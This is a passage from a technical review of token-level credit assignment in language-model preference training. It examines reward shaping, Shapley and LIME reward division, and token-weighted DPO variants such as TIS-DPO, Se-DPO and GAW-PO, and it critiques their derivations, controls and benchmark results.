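The second term applies only to the last token, $T$. Other versions add more sets of shares, such as those from LIME or from the reward model's attention weights, which determine how the model combines information from different tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* had already used attention weights to divide rewards among tokens.

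An outer search chooses the weights by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next weights. Each of 25 trials trains the policy on 80 samples and records the average reward on validation prompts. The first five trials use weights spread evenly over the possible range.

Each trial resumes training from the best policy found so far, so a later set of weights can look better partly because the policy has had more training. The search also measures success with the same reward model that supplies the training reward, so it cannot detect errors in that model.

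### When reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. Careless shaping can change what the policy learns: a bonus for every "certainly" would lead to answers full of the word. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

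$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. They also showed that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. For text, $\gamma$ is normally 1 and the state is the prompt plus the response so far. The intermediate potentials then cancel, and the response's total reward becomes

$$r(x,y) + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

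The starting potential is the same for every response to a prompt, but the final potential can differ between responses. When it does, it can change which response has the highest total. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) credits Grześ with identifying this problem. The usual solution is to set the final potential to zero, although the formula shows that any value works if it is the same for every response to a prompt.

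Koo and colleagues claim that their method meets the condition, but in their proof the potential after $t$ tokens is a weight times the sum of the first $t$ attribution scores. After the last token, the potential equals that weight times the response's reward, plus a constant, so it is neither zero nor independent of the response. The proof adds the shaping to the full original reward, so a weight of 0.8 would multiply the total by 1.8, apart from the constant. Responses would keep the same ranking, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model would count for less.

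The formula in the experiments avoids this problem differently. The shares and the weights each add up to 1, so every response keeps its original total reward.

A second problem is that a potential must depend only on the text so far, but these scores depend on the finished response. For example, suppose the policy has written "Certainly" and can continue with "Paris" or "Paris!". The reward model gives "Certainly Paris!" 1.8 points and "___ Paris!" 2.1, perhaps because the exclamation mark clashes with "Certainly". The table shows the reward from the second word onward, treating "Paris!" as one token.

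| Response | Total reward | One reward at the end | Shapley values | Softmax shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly Paris | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Certainly Paris! | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.15 | 1.66 |

With either division, PPO would learn to write "Paris!", even though that response has the lower total. Choosing "Paris!" also lowers the reward attached to "Certainly", but PPO doesn't account for this because it assumes that a later word can't change an earlier word's reward. The value function doesn't help, since its prediction is the same for both options. Keeping the total unchanged is therefore not enough for this kind of training. Cao and colleagues state a similar invariance theorem for their Shapley rewards, but those rewards also depend on the finished response, so the example applies to them too.

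One division that meets the condition would use as the potential an estimate, made from the unfinished text, of the eventual reward, and would set the potential to zero at the end of the response. Each token would then earn the change in the estimate. If the estimate were exact, that change would be the token's advantage, which Direct Advantage Estimation is designed to estimate.

### Results of the Bayesian optimization study

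Koo and colleagues trained two policies with PPO. For the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, they used a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. For UltraFeedback, they used Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters for the policy and 1 billion for the reward model. The length-adjusted win rates below are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10.

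| Training reward | HH-RLHF: reward | HH-RLHF: win rate | UltraFeedback: reward | UltraFeedback: win rate | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – | 7.20 |
| One reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% | 7.17 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% | 7.28 |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% | 7.81 |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% | 7.28 |
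| SHAP, searched weight | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% | 7.37 |
| LIME, searched weight | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% | 7.59 |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% | 7.61 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% | 7.38 |

The combination of SHAP and LIME beat a single final reward by more than seven points on both datasets. With 805 questions, each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 1.8 points, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain gaps of that size. But this combination was the best of six versions found by search, and the table doesn't report variation between training runs. The other results are mixed. SHAP with a fixed weight had the highest MT-Bench score, but it had a lower reward on HH-RLHF and a lower win rate on UltraFeedback than a single final reward.

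Adding attention to SHAP and LIME made every result worse. The search for weights evidently didn't find the best ones, since giving attention a weight of zero would have avoided the loss. Koo and colleagues attribute this to running too few trials.

Dividing the reward made PPO's value predictions more accurate during training, as expected if intermediate rewards make the eventual total easier to predict. This could happen even if the attribution scores were wrong. A comparison with randomly divided rewards would show how much of the improvement depends on the scores, but Koo and colleagues don't report one.

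### Dividing first among sentences

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy score too finely can amplify the noise, and that people usually judge claims or sentences rather than single tokens. Their method, S2T-RLHF, therefore has two stages.

In the first stage, the method deletes one word at a time from a sentence, for up to three words per sentence, and rescores the whole response. It records the change in reward and the change in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A regression then estimates an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence, the direction in which a change in meaning would raise the reward. A formula from bargaining theory converts these vectors into positive shares.

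If the vectors are orthogonal, the formula has a simple solution. Each sentence has a coefficient $\beta_i$ and a utility $u_i = \beta_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2$, and the bargaining condition is $u_i\beta_i = 1$. Solving gives $\beta_i = 1/\lVert v_i \rVert$ and $u_i = \lVert v_i \rVert$, so a sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. Reversing a vector doesn't change its length, so a sentence whose words lower the reward can get as large a share as one whose words raise it.

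In the second stage, a small network assigns each token a positive share of its sentence's part of the reward. The network learns these token weights together with the policy. Its training never compares a token's weight with how the reward changes when that token changes, so the weights aren't estimates of token effects.

In practice, Chen and colleagues use the shares to rescale the response's single advantage $A$:

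$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the response, $\bar w$ is the average share, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and clipping prevents extreme values. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and an advantage of 2, a token with three times the average share gets an advantage of 4, and one with a fifth of the average share gets 1.2. Both are positive, so a false sentence in a well-rewarded answer still becomes more probable, though perhaps by less. The rescaling also avoids the reversal in the "Paris!" example, as long as the weights don't vary too much between the alternatives.

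Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on HH-RLHF with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often S2T-RLHF won and lost against policies trained in other ways, according to two judges. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini: won | GPT-4o-mini: lost | Larger reward model: won | Larger reward model: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 53.0% | 36.5% | 51.1% | 39.5% |
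| Attention | 51.5% | 38.0% | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% | 43.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% |

S2T-RLHF's lead over SCAR is small, and it lost to SCAR 44.4% to 49.6% on AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts. Each training step took 21 seconds with S2T-RLHF, compared with 12 for a single reward and 27 for SCAR.

Much of the gain over a single reward remains without the estimates of sentence influence. When Chen and colleagues gave every sentence an equal share of the reward and kept the learned token weights, the policy won 51.4% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 38.8%. When they set the shares with the bargaining formula instead, it won 53.3% and lost 38.3%.

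The evidence that S2T-RLHF is more stable is also mixed. In the first 1,000 steps, its training objective changed by 0.001 per step on average, compared with 0.011 for ordinary RLHF, but the reported spread was larger than this difference. Late in training, its policy had drifted further from the starting model than under ordinary RLHF. The clearest sign of an advantage comes from a run with a high learning rate, where the attention and SCAR policies' rewards were below zero for much of training, but S2T-RLHF's were not.

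### Labelling tokens from a language model's edits

An earlier method replaces the reward model's score instead of dividing it. In *TLCR*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the preferred and rejected responses from HH-RLHF and prompted it to improve the rejected one with as few edits as possible. They labelled the tokens that GPT-4 added as positive, those it removed as negative, and the rest as neutral. They then trained a second model to predict the probability $p$ that a token is positive, and gave each token a reward of $2p - 1$.

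With Llama 2 7B as the policy, this method scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for PPO with a single reward. Using the GPT-4 edits as ordinary preference pairs gave only 4.21, so access to those edits doesn't by itself explain the gain. Five people compared 100 sets of four responses and chose the new method's response 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The labels record what GPT-4 chose to edit, and nobody measured whether each edit changed a person's preference. The predictor matched 81.4% of the labels on held-out data, so this figure measures agreement with GPT-4. Because the token rewards needn't add up to any response-level score, they can also create a length preference. When Yoon and colleagues removed the negative rewards, the policy wrote longer responses, which earned more positive rewards, and when they removed the positive rewards instead, it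 wrote shorter ones.

### A faithful division keeps the flaw

Dividing a faulty reward among tokens, whether with Shapley values or advantages, can't repair it. If a reward model adds 0.1 points whenever a response contains "certainly", that bonus raises the word's Shapley value by 0.1, and the policy can learn to exploit the flaw sooner than it would from a single final reward.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a reward among tokens can't correct systematic bias in the reward model. Correcting that bias requires changing the total reward of some responses, which reward shaping is meant to avoid.

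Shapley values could still help a developer find suspicious words, such as those that receive large shares across many responses. They are less suitable for deciding how much reward to subtract. In the "Certainly Paris" example, subtracting the 0.3 points credited to "Certainly" would lower the total from 2.0 to 1.7, still well above the 1.0 for the version without the word, so the policy would still have an incentive to write it. Removing that incentive would require subtracting 1.0, the effect of masking the word in the finished answer. That deduction would be justified only if people confirmed that the word adds nothing.

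Koo, Chen, Yoon and their colleagues did not use token scores to find or correct an error in a reward model. Koo and colleagues came closest when they coloured each token of an UltraFeedback response by its share of the reward. Almost every method gave a large share to the last token, which they attribute to the reward model producing its score there. They did not edit the ending to check whether the reward model overvalued it.

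## Weighting tokens in direct preference optimization

Dividing a reward among tokens requires a reward model and a policy that keeps generating new responses. DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it uses neither. Its loss still contains a separate term for every token, and several groups have tried to improve DPO by giving some of these terms more weight.

### One term for every token

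The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For token $y_t$, let $s_t$ be the prompt $x$ followed by the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, and let

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

The DPO loss for one preference pair is then

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,w} - \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,l}$$

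where $w$ marks the preferred response and $l$ the rejected one. A training step pushes up the log-probability of every preferred token with the same force, $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, and pushes down every rejected token with that force too. If a rejected solution to a maths problem has five correct steps and one wrong one, DPO penalises all six.

A weighted version replaces $\hat r_t$ with $w_t \hat r_t$, which weights that token's contribution to the gradient by $w_t$. The methods differ mainly in how they choose $w_t$.

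### Log-ratios as token rewards

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that $\hat r_t$ can serve as a reward for token $t$, and many weighting methods rely on this. Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the true reward for choosing token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn from that point on, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. For the policy that achieves this maximum,

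$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

If the reward comes only at the end of the response, $r$ is zero for every earlier token, and each of those tokens' log-ratios is the change in $V^*$ that the token brings about. This change has the form of an advantage. The log-ratios likewise add up to the response's total reward minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

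A token's log-ratio reward can still differ from its ordinary advantage. In the "Are whales fish?" example, "not" raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.95 to 1, an advantage of 0.05. If the policy in that example is the reference model, the log-ratio reward of "not" is 0.03 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.005 when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is small, the drift penalty is weak and the best policy almost always answers correctly whichever word it picks, so choosing "not" helps very little.

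The argument assumes that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the sum of the token rewards, and that both responses are complete and answer the same prompt. It also assumes that training has found the best policy, which one pass through a limited dataset won't do.

Even then, preferences between whole responses don't determine how the reward is split among tokens. The log-ratios give one split because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, which plays the same role as centring in Direct Advantage Estimation. With limited data, the split depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

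As evidence that the split is sensible, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong position into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The log-ratios changed at the two errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The edit is a real intervention on the text, but the outcome is the policy's own log-ratio, and the researchers present only a handful of such examples. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites other researchers who found that these rewards can give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks.

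### Why equal treatment might add noise

The most detailed case for weighting comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*. Preferred responses contain some poor tokens and rejected responses some good ones, so DPO pushes many tokens in the wrong direction. To formalise this, Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how often the preferred response has the lower average token reward. If both responses have $n$ tokens, token rewards vary within a range $c$, and the expected gap between the averages is $g$, the limit is

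$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n g^2}{c^2}\right)$$

For 100 tokens and a gap of 0.2, it rises from 1.8% to 37% when the range increases from 1 to 2. So when tokens vary more, more pairs can have a label that contradicts the average.

This is weak support for weighting. The formula gives an upper limit, so the actual rate may be low in both cases. The proof also treats token rewards as independent, which is unrealistic for words in the same sentence. Most importantly, the proof is about wrong labels, and their existence doesn't establish that unequal weights would make the updates more accurate.

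Liu and colleagues then imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every point. Nobody can sample from such a dataset, so they use importance sampling, which reweights the available data to imitate data from another source. The smallest change that turns the real data into the ideal data divides each token's probability by

$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu r_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. In the training objective, dividing a token's advantage by $w_t$ has the same effect on the best policy as making its drift penalty $w_t$ times as strong. The strength of the penalty is what multiplies the log-ratio in DPO, so $w_t$ ends up multiplying $\hat r_t$.

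A large weight gives a token larger updates at the start of training, but it also reduces the change in probability the token needs. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a token worth 0.2 points needs a log-ratio of 2 if its weight is 1, but a log-ratio of only 1 if its weight is 2. The intuitive case for weighting depends on the larger updates, while the mathematical derivation describes the policy at the end of training.

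### Two contrasting models

Since the true token rewards are unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate them with two language models, $\pi^+$, which leans towards good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans towards bad ones:

$$w_t = \exp\!\big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}(\ell_t^+ - \ell_t^-;\ -0.5,\ 1.5)\big)$$

Here $\ell_t^+$ and $\ell_t^-$ are the log-probabilities that $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ give to token $t$, so their difference is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$. Clamping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for preferred responses and −1 for rejected ones, so a token that $\pi^+$ favours counts more in a preferred response and less in a rejected one. They tried three ways of making the two models:

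- **Opposite prompts:** one model receives an instruction to be harmless or helpful, and a copy receives the opposite instruction.
- **Fine-tuning:** one copy learns to imitate the preferred responses and another the rejected ones.
- **DPO:** one copy trains on the preference pairs as they are, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

Liu and colleagues' full loss also has a term from an earlier method, TDPO, for the difference in drift between the two responses. Removing this term hardly changed the results.

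The table uses two invented answers to the question about the capital of France, "Certainly Paris." and "Perhaps Lyon." Each answer counts as three tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the calculation omits the extra term. The "force" columns show the push on each token's log-probability in the next training step.

| Token | $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$ | Weight | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Force in DPO | Force with weights |
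|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.5 | +0.047 | +0.055 |
| Paris | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.2 | +0.047 | +0.149 |
| . | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | +0.047 | +0.045 |
| Perhaps | −0.3 | 1.35 | −0.2 | −0.047 | −0.061 |
| Lyon | −1.0, clamped to −0.5 | 1.65 | −0.3 | −0.047 | −0.074 |
| . | 0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | −0.047 | −0.045 |

In DPO, the log-ratios sum to 0.8 for the preferred answer and −0.4 for the rejected one, so $\Delta$ is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 and the loss is 0.635. With the weights, the sums become 1.37 and −0.66, $\Delta$ is 0.20 and the loss is 0.596. The weighted loss pushes "Paris" about three times as hard as before and "Certainly" only slightly harder.

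The total weight has also risen by about half, because nothing requires the weights to average 1. A weighted run can therefore do better partly because its updates are larger. Every token in a preferred response gets a weight of at least $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, so even a bad token there still becomes more likely.

### Results and controls for TIS-DPO

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, and tested it on adversarial prompts. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged 74.4% of answers safe after plain DPO. That share rose to 75.9% with token weights from opposite prompts, 89.6% with weights from two fine-tuned models, and 96.7% with weights from two DPO models. GPT-4 preferred the last version's answers over those from plain DPO 79.3% of the time. Helpfulness scores barely changed.

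Extra computation doesn't account for the gain. Making two contrasting models triples the computation, but plain DPO reached only 79.8% when it ran for three epochs instead of one. Bad labels also hurt the weighted method less. After the researchers swapped the labels of 20% of the pairs, plain DPO lost 9.2 points and the version with two DPO models lost 3.5.

The results for opposite prompts need checking because their safety, harmfulness, helpfulness and MT-Bench figures for Llama 2 are identical to those reported for TDPO on both PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Only the win rates differ. Either the weights made almost no difference or someone copied a row by mistake.

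Two controls replace the estimated weights. With every weight equal to 1, 74.9% of answers were safe, about the same as for plain DPO, so the improvement comes from the weights. With random weights, only 21% were safe. Liu and colleagues describe the random weights as numbers between the clamping limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they drew those numbers evenly and used them directly, a quarter of the weights were negative, which reverses the update for those tokens. The reversed updates may explain the low figure, in which case it isn't strong evidence that weighting the right tokens matters.

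To check the weights themselves, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which words made a response harmless. In the version with two DPO models, the words GPT-4 named had weights that ranked, on average, at the 88th percentile within their response. This measures agreement with GPT-4's opinion, as they did not change the words to see whether the preference changed.

The weights also have a bias unrelated to meaning: in long responses, they rise with token position in both preferred and rejected text. When Liu and colleagues shrank each weight by 0.5% per position, which cuts the 200th token's weight by 63%, the share of safe answers rose to 97.9%.

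### Where other methods get their weights

*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on sycophancy in dialogue about autism, distinguishes methods that weight tokens, such as TGDPO (2025), from methods that train on only a few selected tokens, such as ConfPO and SePO (both 2025). Zhou and colleagues' T-REG adds a term to the DPO loss that uses its token scores to guide training. Token-weighted DPO and TokenRatio both appeared in May 2026.

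| Method | Source of the token scores |
|---|---|
| T-REG | one model under opposite prompts |
| TIS-DPO | two models with opposite prompts or opposite training |
| TGDPO | token rewards induced by a model already trained with DPO |
| SePO | rewards estimated by a separate "oracle" model |
| ConfPO | the policy's confidence in each token |
| Token-weighted DPO | attention |
| TokenRatio | a token-level preference model |
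| Se-DPO | the policy's own log-ratios, updated during training |

The methods differ in how closely the score depends on what raters chose. DPO rewards and a preference model's scores are learned from the raters' choices. The policy's confidence in a token is the same whichever response the rater picked, so it can at most identify places where the policy is uncertain. A score from opposite prompts reflects what a language model associates with "harmless" or "helpful", which may differ from the raters' understanding. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results of the opposite-prompt version to the difference between the dataset's text and the model's own writing. When they generated the training pairs with the model itself, the share of safe answers was 68.3% with opposite prompts, compared with 49.8% with plain DPO.

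### Weights that change during training

Most of these methods compute their scores once. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO's token rewards keep changing during training. In a run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top 20% of tokens by reward early in training had a 56% overlap with the top 20% at the end. Some of this change is unavoidable, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio starts at zero. The early ranking may be noisy even if the tokens that matter stay the same.

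Their method, Se-DPO, recomputes the weights at every step. To derive a formula, they suppose that each token reward is a true value $r_t^*$ plus independent noise with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Among weights that preserve the total signal $\sum_t w_t |r_t^*|$, the ones that minimise the noise in $\Delta$ are

$$w_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Zhao and colleagues use the policy's current log-ratio as a proxy for the true reward, and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token as a proxy for the noise. That uncertainty correlated strongly (0.86) with how much the token's reward fluctuated late in training. A tiny neural network combines the two numbers into a weight for each token, and the weights average 1 within each response. The weighting adds about 7% to the training time.

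The formula ignores the sign of the reward, so a preferred token gets as much weight for a large drop in likelihood as for an equally large rise. The method also reinforces what the policy has already learned. If the policy learns early to favour "certainly", the word's log-ratio grows, its weight may grow with it, and the next update reinforces it more strongly. The small network learns from the same loss as the policy, so it can reduce the loss by emphasising tokens that already separate the two responses.

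The derivation also contains an error. Zhao and colleagues say that a high weight lets the policy drift further from the reference model, but substituting their own formula for the best policy shows that a high weight penalizes drift more strongly, as in TIS-DPO. The experiments tested the loss as written, so their results remain valid, but the derivation doesn't explain them.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct and preference labels from ArmoRM, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.8% for DPO and 42.5% for TGDPO. Its answers were about 20% longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 47.4% against 38.2%. On MT-Bench, however, it scored 6.9, below both DPO (8.2) and the starting model (7.9). In a run with labels from a different model, it scored above 9 for writing and between 3.9 and 4.6 for reasoning, coding and maths. Zhao and colleagues don't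 give DPO's scores by category, so it is unclear which abilities declined.

To test whether the weights need updating during training, they froze them after the first 4%. This version had a win rate of only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2. But log-ratios are still close to zero at that stage, so the comparison shows only that very early weights are poor. Freezing weights taken from a fully trained model would be a fairer test. They also ran no control with random or shuffled weights.

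### Better controls in a study of rejected tokens

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, report more informative controls. Their method leaves preferred tokens alone and weakens the penalty on rejected tokens that resemble good behaviour. For each rejected token, they compute its gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the token more likely. They compare this with the gradient for the preferred response and with the average gradient for all preferred responses. If either points the same way, penalising the token would also damage good responses, so the token gets a lower weight:

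$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the larger of the two dot products between gradients. In a rejected answer about chemistry, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong.

Because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, the weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. Every rejected token therefore gets a weaker penalty than in DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues tested whether weakening the penalty overall was enough, by giving every rejected token the average weight of 0.489 or a random weight between 0 and 1.

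The table lists their results alongside those of the other methods. OLMo 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 11 benchmarks cover maths, reasoning, coding and factual questions. The AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard figures are win rates against versions of GPT-4.

| Method | Starting model | Test | DPO | Method | Equal weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | Llama 2 7B | safe answers | 74.4 | 96.7 | 74.9 | 21 |
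| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | OLMo 3 7B | 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 41.3 | – | – |
| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 40.5 | – | – |
| Se-DPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8 | 50.6 | – | – |
| Se-DPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 36.2 | 43.3 | – | – |
| GAW-PO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | OLMo 3 7B | 11 benchmarks | 41.0 | 42.0 | – | – |
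| GAW-PO, $\beta$ = 0.002 | OLMo 3 7B | 11 benchmarks | collapses | 47.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

One can't rank the methods from these figures, because the starting models, data and tests differ. TIS-DPO gained 22 points on a safety test and 0.3 on general benchmarks. This may be because a few words can determine whether an answer is safe, while a maths solution can fail in many places, but the two experiments also differ in almost every other respect. TGDPO's gains are of the same order as those Zhou and colleagues reported for T-REG.

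GAW-PO's one-point lead over DPO at the usual $\beta$ is doubtful evidence that its token weights help, because Dutulescu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. With the same learning rate, the two methods behaved similarly at high values of $\beta$.

At $\beta$ = 0.002, the policy can drift much further from its starting point, and the model trained with plain DPO lost almost all its ability. Equal weights prevented most of the damage, so the main benefit came from penalising rejected responses less. Choosing which tokens to penalise less added 2.1 points. More than half of that gain came from one coding test, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% and equal weights scored 62.4%. On the four maths tests, the choice of tokens made almost no difference.

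HumanEval+ scores are also sensitive to small changes in the method. Dutulescu and colleagues replaced the average preferred gradient with the averages of two, four or eight groups of responses. The score stayed near 75.5% with four and eight groups but fell to 63.0% with two. They don't explain the drop, which could come from something narrow, such as how the model formats code. A single test this sensitive is a poor basis for judging whether the weights fall on the right tokens.

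The random weights were also more spread out than GAW-PO's, which may have made them perform worse. Shuffling each response's estimated weights among its tokens would preserve their average and spread. None of these three studies includes that control.

### How close the weights come to causal effects

TIS-DPO's version with two fine-tuned models comes closest to a token effect on preference. With unlimited data, $\pi^+$ would give a token its frequency among preferred responses with the same preceding text, and $\pi^-$ its frequency among rejected ones. By Bayes' rule,

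$$\frac{\pi^+(a \mid s)}{\pi^-(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid s,a)\,/\,P(\text{lose} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{win} \mid s)\,/\,P(\text{lose} \mid s)}$$

Before clamping, the weight of a preferred token is therefore the factor by which choosing it multiplies the odds of winning. When "Sure" raised a response's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, the odds went from 1 to 2.33, so its weight would be 2.33. The weight is the token's advantage on a different scale, so it can be read as a causal effect when a single policy wrote the text.

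When a dataset mixes several authors, a word can get a high weight without having any effect. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak model, "Sure" would get a weight of 1.63. Like any advantage, the weight can also reflect the text that usually follows a word.

The other scores are further from measuring a token's effect on preference. The contrast between two DPO models depends on all the assumptions behind reading log-ratios as rewards. Scoring with opposite prompts changes the instruction rather than the token, and measures the effect on the token's probability. GAW-PO's gradients estimate how a training step on one token would change the probability of good responses. This is a causal effect of the training process, and estimating it may help in choosing weights even if it doesn't reveal what raters care about.

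Higher benchmark scores don't show which tokens affected the preference. A method may raise scores by making updates larger, as TIS-DPO's weights can, or by weakening the penalty on rejected text, as GAW-PO's do. Shuffling the weights among tokens as a control would rule out these explanations, and reversing the weights would be a stricter test of whether their order matters. Neither would rule out a spurious cue, because weights concentrated on "certainly" could beat shuffled weights on any test whose judge also favors the word. To find out whether the weights identify causes, one would replace high-weight and low-weight tokens in finished responses and ask raters to compare the versions. Liu, Zhao, Dutulescu and their colleagues did not run that experiment.

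## Weighting reasoning steps by what happens when they are masked

Some researchers who train models on maths problems mask part of a solution, or change the prompt around it, and use the effect to weight tokens in training. Most of this work uses a program to check the final answer, not human preferences. It is still relevant to RLHF because the researchers derive the weights from an intervention and test whether those weights improve training.

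### One advantage for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for such training, does without PPO's value function. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a checker gives solution $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The solution's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

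*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that every token in a solution, including preamble and filler, gets the same advantage.

### From a masked step to a token weight

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, estimate how much each step matters by masking it. For a problem $x$, let $c$ be the model's reasoning, $a$ its final answer and $c_{-k}$ the reasoning with span $k$ masked. The importance of the span is the fall in the answer's log-probability:

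$$I_k = \log P(a \mid x, c) - \log P(a \mid x, c_{-k})$$

If masking a calculation lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the calculation's importance is $\log 3 = 1.10$. This is a masking effect on the policy's own probability of repeating its answer.

The method finds up to ten spans per solution by searching for arithmetic expressions and sentence boundaries. It replaces each span in turn with a padding token, repeated to keep the length the same. It then rescales the scores within the solution to give weights between 0.5 and 4:

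$$w_k = 0.5 + 3.5 \times \frac{I_k - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}$$

Every token in the span gets this weight, which multiplies the solution's advantage in the policy update. Tokens outside the spans get a weight of 1, and the final answer gets 1.5.

One published example describes a buffet with 36 dishes. Three contain mango salsa, a sixth of the dishes contain fresh mango, and one contains mango jelly. Oliver won't eat mango but can pick it out of two dishes, so he can eat 28. The table gives the published scores and the weights calculated with the formula.

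| Span | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 | 1.92 |
| Total number of dishes: 36 | 172 | 0.85 |
| Dishes with mango salsa: 3 | 211 | 1.04 |
| Fresh mangoes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 | 806 | 4.00 |
| Dishes with mango jelly: 1 | 183 | 0.90 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 646 | 3.20 |
| Oliver can pick mango out of: 2 | 148 | 0.73 |
| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 | 0.50 |
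| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 | 0.94 |

If this solution's advantage were 1.73, the tokens that calculate a sixth of 36 would get 6.9 and those in the final subtraction 0.87. The high weights for the two intermediate calculations look sensible. But the opening phrase, which contains no information about the problem, has the third-highest score, and the subtraction that produces the answer has the lowest. Khandoga and colleagues say the subtraction scores low because it is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. Another possible reason is that the next sentence repeats the number 28, so the answer is still visible to the model when either span is masked.

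The scores are also too large to be what the formula describes. A fall of 806 would divide the answer's probability by $e^{806}$, which is implausible for a two-digit number. The published scores must be on another scale or cover more text than the answer. Rescaling within each solution removes a difference in units but not the influence of additional text.

### Wrong answers and "distractors"

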